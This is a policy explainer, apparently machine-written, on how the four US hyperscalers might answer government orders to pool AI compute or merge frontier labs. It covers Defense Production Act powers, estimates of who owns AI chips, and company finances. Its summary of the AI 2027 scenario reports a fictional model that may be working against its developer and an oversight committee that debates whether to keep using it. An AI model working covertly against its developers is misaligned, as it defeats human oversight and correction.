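# How Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta Would Respond to Orders to Pool AI Compute or Merge Labs

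## What a compute pooling mandate would require

A compute pooling mandate is a government order that requires companies to make AI compute they own available to a single designated project. AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. The US government has never issued such a mandate. If it did, the mandate would mainly affect Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta, which own most of the country's AI chips. All four are hyperscalers, companies that run data centers on the largest scale.

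Compute is valuable because developers can turn it into capability fairly directly. A lab with more chips can train larger models, try more experiments at once and run more copies of the models it builds. Chips are also easier for a government to find than other inputs to AI research, such as ideas, which employees take with them when they leave. A large cluster, meaning tens of thousands of chips that work together on one task, sits in a building that has a known owner and uses a lot of electricity.

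Some people favor a single project because they see AI as a race with China. American labs divide the country's chips among competing training runs, and a pooled effort could attempt a bigger one. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that equals or exceeds human abilities. Others favor pooling for safety. A project with no domestic rival would have less reason to hurry, so it could stop and test, and it would have fewer sites to guard against theft. Critics answer that pooling would end useful competition and concentrate a great deal of power.

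### Four demands on one cluster

"Pooling" could mean anything from giving one customer priority access to compute to dissolving a company's AI division. Suppose a hyperscaler has a cluster of 100,000 chips and rents some to cloud customers while using the rest to train its own models. The government has picked a rival frontier lab (an organization that develops the most capable AI models) to lead a national project, and it wants that lab to get half of the cluster.

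The mildest way to pool compute is a priority order, which requires a company to fill a government contract before other customers' contracts. For example, the government hires a lab, the lab orders computing time on 50,000 chips, and an official rating puts that order ahead of everyone else's. The hyperscaler is paid for a service it already sells, keeps the cluster, and decides who enters the building. But it can no longer tell the lab to wait, and it has to explain the delay to its other customers.

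With an allocation order, officials decide who receives materials, services or facilities, and on what conditions. They would divide the cluster themselves, for example by giving the lab 50,000 chips for a year and leaving the rest to the owner. Commerce Department regulations provide for several types of allocation order. A set-aside reserves capacity for future government-rated orders, a directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it, and an allotment caps the quantity that someone may devote to a particular use. The government could use an allotment to limit the size of the owner's own training runs without giving the lab any chips.

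In a compelled transfer of data centers, the lab or the government would take ownership of the building, chips and power supply, and the hyperscaler would receive compensation. The transfer would be permanent, unlike an allocation order, which eventually expires.

The most severe demand is a forced merger, a government order that combines the staff, models and management of competing frontier labs. The hyperscaler's AI division would merge into its rival, along with all 100,000 chips, its unreleased models and the researchers willing to move. Nobody could stop the other researchers from resigning, so this demand also has the least certain yield.

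This ranking orders the demands by how much they reduce a company's ownership and control, not by how much they would cost it. A priority order covering nearly all of a company's chips could easily hurt it more than the forced sale of one data center.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The obvious legal tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, a few months into the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles survive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I covers priorities and allocations; Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies for companies; and Title VII contains definitions and various powers, including the power to demand information from industry. Title II, which let the president requisition private property, lapsed in 1953.

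The government has used one of the two powers in Title I far more than the other. It regularly uses priority orders in defense procurement, including for software and IT services, according to the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The allocation power is worded much more broadly. It lets the president decide who gets materials, services and the use of facilities, how much they get and on what conditions, so long as he thinks national defense calls for it. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, describes the language as the sort "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching." Officials used the allocation power during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. Presidents have hardly used it since, with the main exception being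 medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

The term "national defense" would probably not constrain a president, because its statutory definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have stretched the concept until the act became a general-purpose tool for economic intervention. In 2023 the Biden administration used Title VII of the act to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. That was a much smaller demand than surrendering half a cluster, and President Trump revoked the order, but Rozenshtein thinks the precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the act does not reach AI at all.

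Title I also calls for the president to formally find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs for the material without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. As worded, section 101(b) requires these findings only when the president uses Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, though the Congressional Research Service presents them as a condition on Title I generally.

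An order for half of one cluster probably would not control the general distribution of anything, so the president could issue it without the findings that section 101(b) requires. An order for the AI chips of all four hyperscalers probably would, because so many other businesses rent computing from those companies. Even then, the president could probably make the findings as long as buyers want more AI chips than manufacturers can supply. The government might also try to avoid the findings by arguing that it was allocating services or facilities, since section 101(b) mentions only material.

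Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime under section 103, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a hyperscaler, but its executives could go to prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, an order that forbids or requires an act, and the penalties for defying one can far exceed $10,000. If a company obeys, section 707 prevents customers from recovering damages for failures that result from compliance. This removes one of the better excuses for refusing, that the cluster's capacity is already contracted to someone else.

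### The expiry date and H.R. 7688

Most of the act's provisions, including Title I, were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but did not. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of the stopgap spending law, moved the date to December 11. The Senate passed the stopgap 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and it became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Later events are consistent with the new date. By mid-September, Fox News was reporting a December expiry (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). On October 8, after the original expiry date, the president announced up to $150 million in Title III money for oil refineries (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American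 Refinery*).

During a lapse, the president could not issue new orders under Title I. That would give a company in the middle of negotiations a real but short-lived advantage, since Congress has always restored the powers. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, one of about ten months in 1990 and 1991 and another in October and November 2025.

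The more lasting question is whether it brings them back unchanged. H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the act to September 30, 2031, and narrow Title I on the way. The House Committee on Financial Services reported the bill in April after a 41-0 vote, though by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion. It would let the president use the powers only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill's text, which Representative Warren Davidson also offered in June as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), contains further changes:

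- An order would have to be "necessary" for national defense, where current law accepts "necessary or appropriate."
- Control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market could last one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days if the president reports to Congress that national defense requires it.
- The maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
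- The president could waive or revise regulations to speed up the procurement of critical technologies under Title I.

The time limit would constrain a pooling mandate most. A national project that depended on controlling the general supply of AI chips would have that control for about 18 months, and the hyperscalers could plan around the end date. The emergency requirement looks weaker than its summary suggests. It is in section 101(b), next to the existing findings, so on a literal reading it too would restrict only control of general distribution and would not affect an order aimed at one cluster. Presidents also declare national emergencies readily. Unlike these two limits, the waiver clause could help the government remove regulatory grounds for refusing an order.

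Congress could also reauthorize the DPA through the annual defense bill. The House adopted an amendment from Representative French Hill that would do so. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the amendment without mentioning any of Davidson's limits. The House passed the bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, and the trade publication MeriTalk reported at the time that the Senate's version had stalled.

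### Which demands existing law covers

Existing law plainly covers a priority order if the hyperscaler already sells the kind of computing time the lab wants. Under the regulations, Rozenshtein explains, a company may reject a rated order for a service it does not perform, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A company that had built the cluster purely for its own research could try the first ground. It could also argue that the statute ranks the government's contract above any other "contract or order," and that a training run for its own model is neither. These arguments concern particular clusters, though, and would not help a large cloud provider much.

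An allocation order falls in the arguable category. The DPA's text favors the government, since a data center is clearly a facility and the president may attach conditions. But the allocation power has rarely been used, and under the major questions doctrine, courts hesitate to find vast powers in ambiguous statutes. President Trump says the DPA and other existing laws let the government rein in AI, while experts cited by Phillips warn that nobody has tested these laws on frontier models.

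Much would depend on what the lab received and for what purpose. Federal emergency agencies have taken the view that the act can force a company to accept contracts for things it does not ordinarily make, but Baker, in Rozenshtein's account, finds no clear support for this in the text. Supplying fifty thousand chips on ordinary cloud terms would mean providing an existing product to a new recipient. If the hyperscaler had to rewrite the lab's software for chips of its own design, or lend engineers to keep the training run going, the order would look more like a demand for a new product. Korean War allocations also benefited private manufacturers by sending them metal, but those manufacturers were making identifiable military goods. A lab training a general-purpose model that it may later sell in competition with the chips' owner is a harder case.

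The Defense Production Act does not let the government force a company to transfer its data centers. The requisition power that would have allowed this lapsed in 1953, and the power to allocate the use of a facility does not include taking title to it. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 comes close. It lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but it concerns articles and materials for the armed forces, so it is a poor fit for computing time supplied to a private lab. Congress could pass a new requisition law, and the Constitution would then require the government to pay just compensation.

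Existing law also does not cover a forced merger. Antitrust law lets the government block mergers and break up companies, but no statute gives it a general power to force unwilling companies to merge. Title VII of the DPA provides for voluntary agreements among companies, with some protection from antitrust suits, and for a reserve of industry executives who volunteer for government service. Because these provisions are voluntary, they could help labs that wanted to combine their work but could not force others to do so.

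But a government can get most of what it wants without either of the two missing powers. It could renew an allocation order every year and attach conditions on which models the owner may train, which customers it may serve and how it must guard the site. The hyperscaler would still own the cluster and report it as an asset. This arrangement, in which the government controls a company's main decisions but ownership stays private, is usually called soft nationalization. Contracts, licenses and partial shareholdings can also produce it, as can the mere prospect of an order. Baker observes that officials can sometimes get a result through consultation simply because the authority might exist, and Rozenshtein applies this to the Pentagon's threat in February 2026 to use the DPA against the AI lab Anthropic. On that view, the uncertainty over allocation orders also helps the government, at least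 until a company tests them in court.

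## What each of the four companies owns and would lose

How hard a company fights a pooling order, and what it asks for if it bargains, should depend on what it would lose. Microsoft and Amazon rent much of their AI compute to other businesses, including labs they have invested in. Meta keeps its chips mainly for its own products and research. Alphabet rents out a large part of its compute and also runs one of the leading labs.

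### Who owns the chips

The companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own, so the best public figures are estimates from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Epoch starts with chip makers' sales. Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute, has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch splits that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips). For example, analysts had attributed about 11% of Nvidia's 2024 data center revenue to Meta. If that share had held in 2025, Nvidia's portion of Meta's capital spending would have shrunk during an AI building boom, so Epoch raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13%. Epoch credits Google and Amazon with the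 chips they each design.

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. The seventh generation of Google's own AI chip, the TPU, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for differences in memory and software. Epoch considers it most accurate for training models, where processing power is usually the limit.

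Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier version of the estimate put their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so the figure could be wrong by several points.

The chip counts behind these shares are now a year old and much too low. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that the world's AI compute would roughly triple in 2026, as it had in 2025. Spending since then fits that projection. The four companies' combined capital spending exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's quarterly tally, *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

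The 71% is also a share of world compute. The five companies' share of American-owned compute must be higher, because the world total includes Chinese and other foreign owners. Their share of the compute located in the United States could be much higher or lower than 71%, since American companies often build data centers abroad and Epoch AI estimates who owns chips but not which country they are in. The share located in the United States matters more for a mandate, because officials could much more easily enforce an order on a data center in Virginia than on one in Ireland.

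Google owns the most AI compute of any company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, with TPUs making up almost 4 million of them. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the total, less than any one of the four companies.

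Rough totals for Microsoft and Amazon follow from Epoch's other numbers. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the five companies' 71% comes to about 14 million. Subtracting Google's and Meta's chips leaves about 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Epoch estimates that Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spend on Nvidia chips in a ratio of roughly 3 to 2 to 1. Applying that ratio to Meta's total gives Microsoft about 3.5 million and Oracle a little over 1 million, which leaves about 2.3 million for Amazon. The Microsoft and Amazon figures could each easily be off by half a million.

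### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much compute each leading lab was using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

| Lab | Compute in use (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
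|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Chips take time to install, so not all of the 20 million sold were running. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five labs used 38% of them. If it takes two, about 12 million were running and the labs used around half. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute and that the five labs together probably used less than half.

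Much of the rest probably goes to smaller AI developers, businesses running openly available models, research in fields such as biology and robotics, and recommender systems, which pick the posts and advertisements each person sees.

A pooling mandate could therefore give a national project a lot of compute that no leading lab uses today. Half of what the four companies owned at the end of 2025 was about 6.5 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than all five labs were using. But the share of compute outside the labs is shrinking. OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling each year, while the world's has been tripling. In one Epoch scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute between them, both grow at OpenAI's pace, and use about 80% within five years. The later an order came, the more of the compute it covered would already be in use by one of the labs.

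### A price for half the compute

Rental prices give a rough value for half of each company's compute. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, as its compute grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Using the midpoint of that range, OpenAI paid around $15,000 per H100-equivalent for the year. That is close to the yearly cost of renting an H100 at $2 an hour for 80% of the time, the rate and usage Epoch assumes when it checks its estimate of CoreWeave's chips against CoreWeave's revenue.

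| Company | AI compute, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Capital spending forecast for 2026 | Yearly rent on half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 5.0 | $195–205 billion | $38 billion |
| Microsoft | about 3.5 | $170 billion | $26 billion |
| Amazon | about 2.3 | $220 billion | $17 billion |
| Meta | 2.3 | $135–145 billion | $17 billion |

Buyers who need compute quickly pay more for it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Even allowing for the second site, that is probably well above $15,000 a year per H100-equivalent.

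The last column shows what each company would lose if the government took half its compute and paid nothing. But under a priority order, the company is paid on its regular terms. If the government or a lab paid market rent, the direct loss would be close to zero, and the damage would come from the work the company could no longer do on those chips.

Renting half of the four companies' compute would cost just under $100 billion a year at 2025 quantities and prices, and both have risen since. OpenAI, the lab with the largest compute budget on public record, planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. No lab could pay for a pool this size out of its current budget, so the government would need either a very large appropriation from Congress or a way to make the companies accept less than market rent. The companies have much more reason to fight below-market rent than an appropriation.

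### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft is in the strongest financial position of the four. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* gives revenue of $92.3 billion for the quarter to September 2026 and free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, of $18.6 billion. The other three had negative free cash flow in that quarter. Microsoft reported cloud revenue of $49.1 billion for the same quarter of 2025, and it now has $677 billion of commercial contracts still to fulfill, with about 30% of that due as revenue within a year. It is also short of capacity. In October it cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

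Half of Microsoft's compute is about 1.75 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly what OpenAI was using from all its suppliers at the end of 2025. The effect of an order on Microsoft would therefore depend heavily on which lab received the compute. If OpenAI led the national project, it would already be using some of the chips, and Microsoft would benefit as an investor. If Anthropic or Google DeepMind led it, Microsoft might have to move OpenAI and its own business customers off the chips to make room for a competitor.

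Amazon depends heavily on its cloud division for profit. Amazon (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS) rose 39% in a year to $46.0 billion. That was less than a quarter of the company's sales, but AWS produced $17.8 billion of its $28.1 billion in operating income. Amazon's free cash flow over the previous twelve months was negative $42.4 billion, and its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it published the results, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

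Amazon both invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, much as Microsoft does with OpenAI. It recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in one quarter of 2025. At one campus in Indiana, it supplies Anthropic with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, using its own Trainium chips. That campus alone would meet over 40% of an order for half of Amazon's compute. A national project under Anthropic would therefore take over a largely existing arrangement, while one under OpenAI would have to adapt to Trainium or limit itself to Amazon's Nvidia chips.

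### Alphabet

Alphabet has the most compute to lose and the most competing uses for it. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to the cloud division, including business customers' use of its Gemini models. DeepMind shares the other half with advertising, search and other internal work. DeepMind accounts for between a third and two-fifths of Alphabet's compute, including the chips that run Gemini for cloud customers.

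An order to pool half of Alphabet's AI compute could take the cloud division's entire allocation. To protect its cloud customers, Alphabet would have to take the chips from DeepMind and from the systems behind its advertising revenue instead. It would presumably spread the loss, but every option would hurt a business that is growing or one that funds the others.

Alphabet would still have to pay its existing commitments in the meantime. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion of future commitments in Alphabet's October filing, some running past 2031. About $924 billion is for purchases, and the rest is mostly for leases that have yet to begin. Alphabet's free cash flow was already negative $9.1 billion that quarter. It could afford an allocation order at market rent, but a below-market rent would leave it paying for data centers it had planned to fill with better-paying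 customers.

Alphabet's reliance on TPUs gives it some protection. Only about 1 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents are in chips from other makers, so an order for half of its compute would have to include at least 1.5 million in TPUs. Anthropic already rents TPUs and could use more of them quickly. A lab that wrote its software for Nvidia chips would first need months of engineering work, probably with Google's help, which would be harder to compel than access to the chips.

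### Meta

Meta has no cloud division. It rents capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and it signed a new agreement with AWS in the third quarter. An order that covered all four companies would therefore affect Meta both through its own data centers and through its suppliers.

Outside estimates from mid-2025 had Meta's compute split about evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems, and the company has since shifted toward frontier AI. The recommender systems support an advertising business that provides nearly all of Meta's revenue, which was $64.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). If Meta lost half its compute, or about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, it would almost certainly protect advertising and cut the lab, which was using about 1 million. An allocation order could therefore shut down most of the lab for as long as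 the order lasted, even though it would formally leave the lab intact.

An order in 2027 could also come at a bad time for Meta, after it had paid for the chips and before its new Muse product had earned much. Muse Wonder, which Meta (2026) calls its first frontier model, came out only in the third quarter. Meta told investors that the Muse product needs a lot of compute, but that it expects running it to become more than ten times as efficient within a year, which should eventually make the product profitable.

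Meta owns 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the buildings once they open in 2028 and 2029. Shared ownership would complicate a forced transfer because the government would also have to compensate the other owners. It would offer little protection against an allocation order, which concerns how the chips are used.

### Is a paid allocation ordinary business?

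Microsoft and Amazon would hardly mind a small allocation order as long as somebody paid, since renting out compute is already their business. An order for 50,000 H100-equivalents would take about 2% of Amazon's compute, which is a tenth of what it supplies to Anthropic at one campus. Companies also rent to direct competitors when the price is good enough. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, its competitors in frontier AI.

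The comparison gets worse as the order grows, mainly because the companies have no idle chips to offer. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as fast. AWS had $578 billion in unfilled orders, according to a Chinese report on the same call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). To hand over half its chips, Amazon would have to turn away customers it had already signed. The Defense Production Act would protect it from their lawsuits, but the customers could still move to a cloud company that had to hand over a smaller share of its chips, and some would stay there after the order expired.

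Amazon earns more from those customers than the rent on their chips. Jassy also said that when businesses spend more on AI with AWS, they buy more of its ordinary storage, networking and computing. A single lab training one very large model would buy far less of these. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reports that in late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts the company turns down some AI business because it does not want all its demand to come from one kind of service. He added that Microsoft has to fund its own research and models. An order to allocate half its compute would force Microsoft to accept the kind of contract it has been refusing.

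If demand for AI fell while data centers were still being built, a government promise to rent half of a company's chips at 2026 prices would look like a rescue. Amazon, with its large cash outflow, might then ask for an allocation it would oppose today. Investors already worry about how much the four companies are spending, and some of Microsoft's rivals are relying more on capital markets to pay for construction, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026).

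### What a forced merger would take

A forced merger would take less compute from Alphabet and Meta than an order to pool half their chips. If each lab left with only the compute it was using at the end of 2025, Alphabet would lose about 1.6 million H100-equivalents and Meta about 1 million, less than half of what each company owned. But they would lose that compute permanently, along with the labs' models and researchers.

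Losing its AI lab to a merger would hurt Alphabet severely, though how severely depends on the terms. Alphabet sells Gemini through Google Cloud and also uses AI models in its search engine. If the merged lab licensed its models back to Alphabet, those products could continue, but Microsoft and Amazon could presumably get the same license, and Alphabet would lose the advantage of having its own models. Alphabet would still have its chip business. Google now sells complete TPU systems to outside customers, and the merged lab would be an obvious buyer, but selling chips is a much smaller ambition than owning a leading lab.

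Meta's case is different because its lab contributes little to current income. The company could lose Muse Wonder and keep selling advertisements with its existing recommender systems. Its profits might rise for a year or two because it would no longer pay for frontier research. But it would lose the main purpose of an investment program worth at least $135 billion this year. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls the company's votes and is planning a new class of non-voting stock that would protect that control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). His belief in the program would therefore matter more than any shareholder's relief at the savings.

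Microsoft and Amazon have less to lose as lab owners, since Epoch judges their internal labs to be much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. But they would still have reasons to object. Jassy expects there to be six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, and Amazon's Bedrock service makes money by offering customers a choice among them. A merger would leave it fewer models to offer. It would also weaken both companies when they negotiate rents, because a merged national lab would have no rival bidder of its own size. OpenAI and Anthropic now bid against each other for capacity, which helps explain why the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% by May 2026.

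## The AI 2027 scenario, in which the companies agree to consolidation

A government that cannot force a merger could still get one if the companies agreed to it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which they do. It follows AI development month by month up to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario's steps involving compute take place in August and November 2027, so they cannot yet be checked against real events.

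### From a contingency plan to a deal

The leading American lab in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, whose American competitors start out three to nine months behind. By August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute. All American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%, nearly all of it used by a single company, DeepCent.

In February 2027 a White House staffer gives the president a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization of OpenBrain. The president's advisers, who are tech industry leaders, argue that nationalization would destroy what makes the company valuable, and he decides to impose stricter security requirements instead. In July the trailing companies realize they are falling out of the race and lobby for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. They fail because OpenBrain already has the president's support.

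By August, AI systems do most of the AI research, and officials draw up plans in case China threatens the American lead. One plan is to use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. At this stage, the plan doesn't require the companies' consent.

In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, and the government puts its own people on a joint Oversight Committee with OpenBrain's management. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using the suspect model, and a "slowdown" ending, in which it votes 6 to 4 to reassess. In the latter, OpenBrain shuts the model down and trains a safer, less capable one, while DeepCent, only two months behind,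 catches up.

The companies consolidate in November of the slowdown ending, because OpenBrain needs a way to protect its lead. The president negotiates with the leaders of the other American companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across cognitive work. They want to keep their power, and they trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does. They agree to support a form of soft nationalization in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the top five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of compute rises from 20% to 50%, as planned in August, and the added 30 percentage points come from the 50 that other American companies had held.

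In exchange, the executives get real power. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten tech executives, from OpenBrain and its former competitors, and five to ten government officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AIs should behave. Members can read logs of one another's conversations with the AIs, which makes it harder for any of them to plot against the rest.

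### What the footnotes add

AI 2027 says in its footnotes on the August plan that taking the companies' data centers would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted, but that the government might buy them off by bringing them into the project. It also says that the November deal is politically and legally possible because the leaders cooperate. They don't sue, and they accept token payments for the compute instead of holding out for astronomical ones. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure.

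The scenario is no evidence that a president could win a dispute over compute, because the companies in it agree to consolidate. It also does not show that the Defense Production Act gives the government enough power to consolidate compute. The act cannot force a sale, so a real consolidation would need willing sellers or an allocation order that the government kept renewing.

Another footnote explains why OpenBrain stops at 50% when American companies have 70%. The remaining chips are scattered among small clusters, run critical applications, or would be too hard to gather and secure.

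According to another footnote, OpenBrain has its original 20% in collaboration with a large cloud provider, the only one mentioned in this part of the story. The president bargains with the companies that run AGI projects as though each owned its chips. In December 2025, the leading labs other than OpenAI were using somewhere between 27% and 37% of the world's running AI compute, close to the 30% that changes hands in the story. But Anthropic rented its share, so even if its leaders had agreed to everything the president asked, they would have had few chips to sell.

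Kokotajlo and colleagues also state that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. They wrote the race ending first, from what seemed most plausible to them, then went back to the branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. They prefer slowing down to racing, but they do not endorse many of the other choices in either branch. Their summary of *AI 2027* includes the consolidation only in the slowdown ending, which they built to reach a particular outcome. That ending therefore shows one way the companies might come to agree, but gives little evidence of how likely they are to do so.

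### What the companies' consent depends on

The executives must first believe there is an emergency. In the scenario, they have seen the leaked memo, they know China is close behind, and AI is visibly improving every month. Warnings alone have not been enough. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserted that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and the government still has not ordered the labs to combine.

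The emergency in the scenario also comes at a time that makes a merger easier, because the companies that must give up their labs are already losing to OpenBrain, whose cheap public model beats anything they sell. If the labs were roughly level when the emergency came, each company would have more to give up and a better claim to lead the project.

The president must also reach a deal with every company at once. If four of the five trailing companies closed their AGI projects, the fifth could pick up their customers and hire any researchers who did not want to work for OpenBrain, so each company has a reason to let the others sign first. The president could make every deal conditional on all the others, or threaten to punish the last holdout, but the scenario doesn't explain how he gets all five to agree.

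The leaders must also be able to commit their shareholders, which is probably the weakest part of the story. The executives receive seats on a committee that may control the most powerful technology in the world, while the shareholders receive token payments. At market rent, half of the four hyperscalers' compute would bring in almost $100 billion a year. Zuckerberg could ignore a shareholder revolt because he controls Meta's votes, but the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon could not. Executives also hold much of their wealth in company stock, so a deal that ruined the shareholders would cost them a lot of money.

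Finally, the handover has to be fast. In the story, the talks, sale and transfer all seem to fit into about a month. There is some support for this in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of such a lab. New chip orders take months or years, but a government could redirect existing capacity within weeks, provided the receiving lab can get it running. That is much harder if the lab must first rewrite its software for TPUs or Trainium. OpenBrain's AI programmers, which are better than any human, would shorten this work, but a lab that received the chips before such programmers existed would need longer.

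Researchers are harder to transfer than chips. jhallard argues that a government can replace a board but cannot make researchers stay or work hard. Important people leave, the remaining teams slow down, and the government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier. jhallard adds that this protection weakens as labs automate their research, because power shifts to a small group of executives, whom governments have long experience pressuring. In *AI 2027* the AIs do nearly all the research by the summer of 2027, so it makes sense that the president negotiates only with company leaders. A merger ordered before that point would in effect need the researchers' consent as well.

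### Other forecasts and proposals for a single project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that a government AGI project will exist in some form by 2027 or 2028. He expects officials to act late and then all at once, as they did when COVID-19 arrived, after a frightening demonstration of AI or the discovery that China has infiltrated the labs. He stresses that he is mainly predicting the project, not judging whether it would be good.

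Aschenbrenner writes that the leading labs will "voluntarily" merge, and the quotation marks are his. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the big cloud companies, the labs and the government, and doesn't think the government has to nationalize any company. His precedent for consent is the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. That precedent is weak, because promising to test models is a much smaller concession than giving up a lab. He doesn't work out the details of the merger, including what would happen to a company that refused.

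Aschenbrenner's version of consolidation would be much easier for a hyperscaler to accept than the one in *AI 2027*. He expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the project to build an enormous new cluster with the cloud companies as contractors. Once the dangerous period had passed, the companies could go back to developing civilian products. A company offered those terms might lobby to be included.

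*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the whole forecast. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet the US government mostly buys them from private companies and often is not the largest customer. Nationalizing those companies would be expensive and would not make the country safer. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence will resemble nuclear weapons more than the internet, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. If he is wrong, a president has little reason to want more than a large contract with the AI companies.

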